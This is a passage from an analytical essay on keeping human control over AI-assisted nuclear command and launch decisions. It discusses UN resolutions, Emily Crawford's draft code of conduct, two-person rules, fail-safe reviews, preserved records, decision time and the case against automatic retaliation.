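India abstained on the resolution without rejecting human control. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) compares the resolution with India's 2026 statement at the Conference on Disarmament. Both state that human judgment must remain at the core of nuclear decisions.

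### Is any of this binding?

Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. Other meetings that year produced little. *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the NPT's review conference failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons. In June, governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva for three days of informal talks on military AI, the first such talks under UN auspices (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026).

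On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, as 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports. The parties regard any use of nuclear weapons as illegal, so in their view requiring a human decision would reduce the chance of a launch without making it lawful.

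None of these meetings gave the nuclear-armed states a binding duty of human control. A state can sometimes bind itself by making a public promise. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had done so when its president and ministers announced an end to atmospheric nuclear tests. The Court looked for an intention to be bound, and said that judges should read such statements narrowly if they limit a state's freedom. The pledges on AI would probably fail that test, because they mostly describe existing policy in vague terms. Crawford notes a similar dispute among lawyers over whether nuclear powers' assurances not to attack certain states with nuclear weapons are binding or merely political.

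If states made human control a legal duty, a government that let software launch a missile would breach that duty even if the target was lawful and the software had passed every test. One advantage is that the victims would not have to prove what anyone knew or intended.

The duty would help much less in the more likely case, where a president approves a launch because of a false warning. The state would have met its duty as soon as the president approved the launch, and could even cite that approval as evidence that it had acted properly.

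### What would the person in control need?

Human approval adds little protection if the person approves almost everything. An officer who wrongly accepts 99 of every 100 false alarms prevents only 1% of the errors, but becomes the obvious person to blame for the rest.

Fair blame requires that the person understood the situation, could intervene and was free to choose. For a nuclear launch, that would mean at least the following:

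- The leader and the warning officers know which parts of the briefing came from software, and how often that software is wrong.
- They have some evidence that does not depend on the same software or sensors.
- They have time to compare the two.
- The leader can choose a lawful option, and can choose to wait.
- Nothing launches unless a person acts.

The last condition is easy to overlook, because "oversight" could describe a system that fires unless someone stops it. If the officer in charge faints before the deadline, a system that only allows a veto will launch the missiles, while one that needs approval will not. The American phrase "positive human actions" rules out a veto system, at least for carrying out the president's decision, but the Biden–Xi statement does not clearly do so.

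These conditions need not all depend on the president. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that humans can have meaningful control over a system through the people who design it as well as those who use it. At least one of these people must understand what the system can do and accept that others may rightly blame them for its effects. This fits nuclear decisions fairly well, since an engineer can spend a year testing a classifier that a president has only a few minutes to question. It also makes it harder for designers to avoid responsibility by citing the president's approval. But an engineer can accept responsibility for a warning system without knowing what the president will do with its output, so the engineer and the president may not control the launch even between them.

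Mennesson and Harjani name the definition of control, the meaning of oversight and accountability under secrecy as questions that still need answers.

### Emily Crawford's draft code

Crawford, a professor of law at the University of Sydney, has drafted 15 rules for a code of conduct on NC3. Six state what she regards as existing legal obligations, and the other nine recommend good practice. She wants the code to be non-binding because she thinks states are unlikely to agree on a treaty about anything so secret.

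Her model is the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, under which states give notice of missile launches and report on their missile policies each year. She counts 144 members, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France and India. The precedent is weaker than she suggests. Satellites can detect a missile test whether or not a government announces it, but a launch procedure can stay secret for decades, so a government gives up more by disclosing it.

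**Rule 4**, which Crawford lists as a legal obligation, requires states to instruct all nuclear personnel in the law of armed conflict and to teach commanders about command responsibility. It addresses the failure of someone who knows the facts but not the law. Crawford adds that crews must be "secure in the knowledge" that any launch order is lawful, so trained legal advisers should take part in every stage of the decision.

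Under Rule 5, also in the legal part, operators should know that they must not obey a manifestly illegal order. This would matter if a crew learned that it was about to destroy a city for revenge, but a crew that has only coordinates could not tell from them that the order was illegal.

The two rules are also in tension. If commanders assure a crew that lawyers have checked every order, the crew has less reason to question one. Trusting that assurance is sensible if the lawyers could check the facts, but dangerous if they relied on an untested AI estimate.

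**Rule 7** recommends an accountable national command authority and a rule that two people must agree to every launch decision and every step in carrying it out. Crawford advises against letting AI replace either person.

Rule 14 recommends that NC3 systems always keep humans in the chain of decision and that AI never make the decision to launch. The rule is meant to stop false alarms from causing a launch, with Stanislav Petrov as the example. But Petrov's job was only to judge the warning, so a state could give that job to a classifier, leave the launch decision to the president, and still obey the ban on AI launch decisions. The requirement to keep humans in the chain might protect his job, but it does not specify which jobs humans must keep. A better rule would also require a person with independent evidence to judge the warning.

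Crawford says the second part of her code reflects the known practice of nuclear-armed states and is "not found in law". Rules 7 and 14 are in that part, so she does not claim that human control of a nuclear launch is already a legal duty.

### Lawyers and second approvals

Lawyers can prevent a planner from putting an unlawful option on the president's list. Additional Protocol I already requires its parties to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, though it does not require a lawyer to approve each attack. Crawford's proposal would go further by also putting a lawyer in the launch conference.

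During a six-minute call, a lawyer could say that one option is plainly illegal, but could hardly check a new casualty estimate. The lawyer would also see the same software output as everyone else. Afterwards, the president could say that a lawyer had approved the strike, and the lawyer could reply that the facts had come from the military. To avoid this, the lawyer should state in the advice which facts he or she is assuming and who checked them. Lawyers still have to do most of their work in peacetime, when they can send a plan back for revision.

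Two-person rules address a different failure. Crawford is mainly concerned with someone who "went rogue" and tried to launch a weapon illegally. Taken literally, Rule 7 would also end the American president's sole authority to order a launch.

The political scientist Richard Betts and the lawyer Matthew Waxman have proposed a narrower change. Before the United States could use nuclear weapons first, the secretary of defense would have to certify that the president's order was genuine, and the attorney general that it was legal. Critics object that this would limit the president's constitutional powers as commander-in-chief. It could also leave the country unable to respond if either official was dead or out of reach, though that matters less for first use, when there is usually more time.

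A second person is much less useful when both people are prone to the same mistake. Suppose each of two officials has a one-in-five chance of believing a false alarm. If they judge independently, both will believe it one time in 25. If they see the same faulty display and always react the same way, both will believe it one time in five, as often as one person would. A two-person rule therefore adds little protection unless the second official has separate evidence and permission to disagree.

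Requiring two people to agree can also make each feel less responsible, because each can count on the other to object. But if both knowingly approve an unlawful attack, each can be fully guilty of it under the law.

### Fail-safe reviews and preserved records

In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own nuclear forces and warning systems for ways an accident, a cyberattack, a false alarm or an unauthorised act could lead to a launch. This is broader than a legal review of a weapon because it covers the whole system, including what could go wrong even if every part is lawful. Reviewers could find, for instance, that two displays depend on the same software, or that staff have been using a chatbot to write part of a nuclear briefing.

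The United States has some experience with such reviews. In 1990 the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, set up a panel under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. After the panel's work, the Navy changed its missile submarines so that a crew needs a code from outside the submarine to get the launch key. In the defense act for 2022, Congress ordered a new independent review of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants other nuclear-armed states to conduct their own reviews.

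A review also affects who deserves blame later. Before the review, a defence minister may not know that the warning software confuses certain rockets with missiles. If the minister reads that finding and keeps the software anyway, ignorance is no longer an excuse. That could give officials a reason to avoid asking for a review, so it helps if a legislature makes reviews compulsory.

The main objection is secrecy. Outsiders cannot check a classified review, and an enemy could exploit the weaknesses in a published one. A government can also announce that it has completed a review without fixing anything. The government could publish the date, the reviewers' names and how many of the recommendations it has carried out without revealing the weaknesses. This would not be enough to reassure an enemy, but a legislature could see if, for example, 30 of 40 recommendations were still outstanding.

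Records deal with the problem of proof. International law already requires states to investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces, but it contains no specific rule on keeping the logs of warning software. Besides a copy of the software and a log of what the screens showed, an investigator would need:

- the software's settings and the confidence it stated;
- the raw sensor data, including anything the software filtered out;
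- a recording of the launch conference;
- the options that planners or software considered and left out.

The raw data are especially important because, if the state keeps only what appeared on the screen, the record may prove that the president was shown 200 missiles but not that the radar detected none.

The government that holds these records may be the one under investigation, and it could alter or destroy them. One partial remedy is to deposit a hash of each file with another institution. A hash is a short string of characters, calculated from the file, that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. The hashes would expose later tampering without revealing anything useful about the contents, but they would not help if the government withheld the files.

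Records can also add to the pressure on officers to agree with the software, because every disagreement is logged. Investigators should therefore examine cases in which officers wrongly followed the software as closely as those in which they wrongly overruled it.

### More time to decide

More time addresses a failure that the other measures cannot fix. A president with two hours can ask for the second radar's data, call the other government and hear from someone who disagrees. If the president launches without asking, the lack of information is largely the president's fault.

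At a forum before the December 2026 conference on the ban treaty, speakers warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders with less time to weigh their options (Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). Two of Crawford's other rules are meant to protect that time. In Rule 10, she recommends a secure hotline between nuclear-armed states and suggests a system called CATALINK. In Rule 12, she asks states not to attack another state's NC3 in reprisal, partly so that its leaders have time to process intelligence. A hotline works only if the caller believes the answer, and a government would deny launching a surprise attack whether or not it had launched one.

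The most effective step would be to stop relying on launch on warning, though this would risk losing the silo missiles. A promise to wait would change what officers practise, what planners prepare and what the president expects to hear on the call. Those changes could improve the decision even if an enemy doubted the promise, which outsiders can't verify because a president could break it with one order.

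A state could also adopt a narrower rule, under which no one may recommend a launch until two kinds of sensor with separate software have indicated an attack. This might delay a launch by a few minutes, and if the attack came from a nearby submarine, the state could lose its silo missiles in that time.

### Would automatic retaliation deter better?

Some strategists might object to human control itself because it lets an enemy hope that a surviving leader will hold back out of mercy, shock or fear of a second attack. Automatic retaliation would remove that hope. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this logic with older ideas about leaders who deliberately limit their own options.

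They have also tested it in a survey experiment, which asked British members of Parliament and samples of the public about an imaginary crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia. Automated nuclear threats could seem more credible to participants, and could be more effective, than threats that humans would carry out. Politicians are a better sample than students, but the crisis was still imaginary. Participants also only had to be told that the system was automatic, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemy.

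It is hard to convince an enemy that retaliation is automatic, because a leader has every reason to announce that nobody can stop the machine while secretly keeping a way to stop it. The enemy knows this, so some of its doubt about retaliation returns. If there really is no way to stop the machine, a false detection could destroy both countries. Automatic retaliation also has less benefit for a state with submarines at sea, whose crews may already have orders to follow if their government is destroyed.

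Automatic retaliation would also be very difficult to carry out lawfully. Planners would choose the targets and judge the expected civilian harm in advance, perhaps by years, and nobody could cancel the attack if an army had left its base or refugees had moved in. Such an attack could hardly meet the strict conditions for a reprisal either.

It would not always be hard to say who was responsible, though. If a president orders engineers to build a simple system that fires at ten cities after detecting nuclear explosions on home soil, the president has chosen to attack those cities, even if the president is dead when it fires. The advisers and planners who helped would also have had months to refuse. Responsibility is less clear if the system learns for itself what counts as an attack and then fires because of an earthquake. Even then, a leader who switched it on after reading the test results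 would deserve more blame than one who approved a launch after looking at a false display for four minutes.
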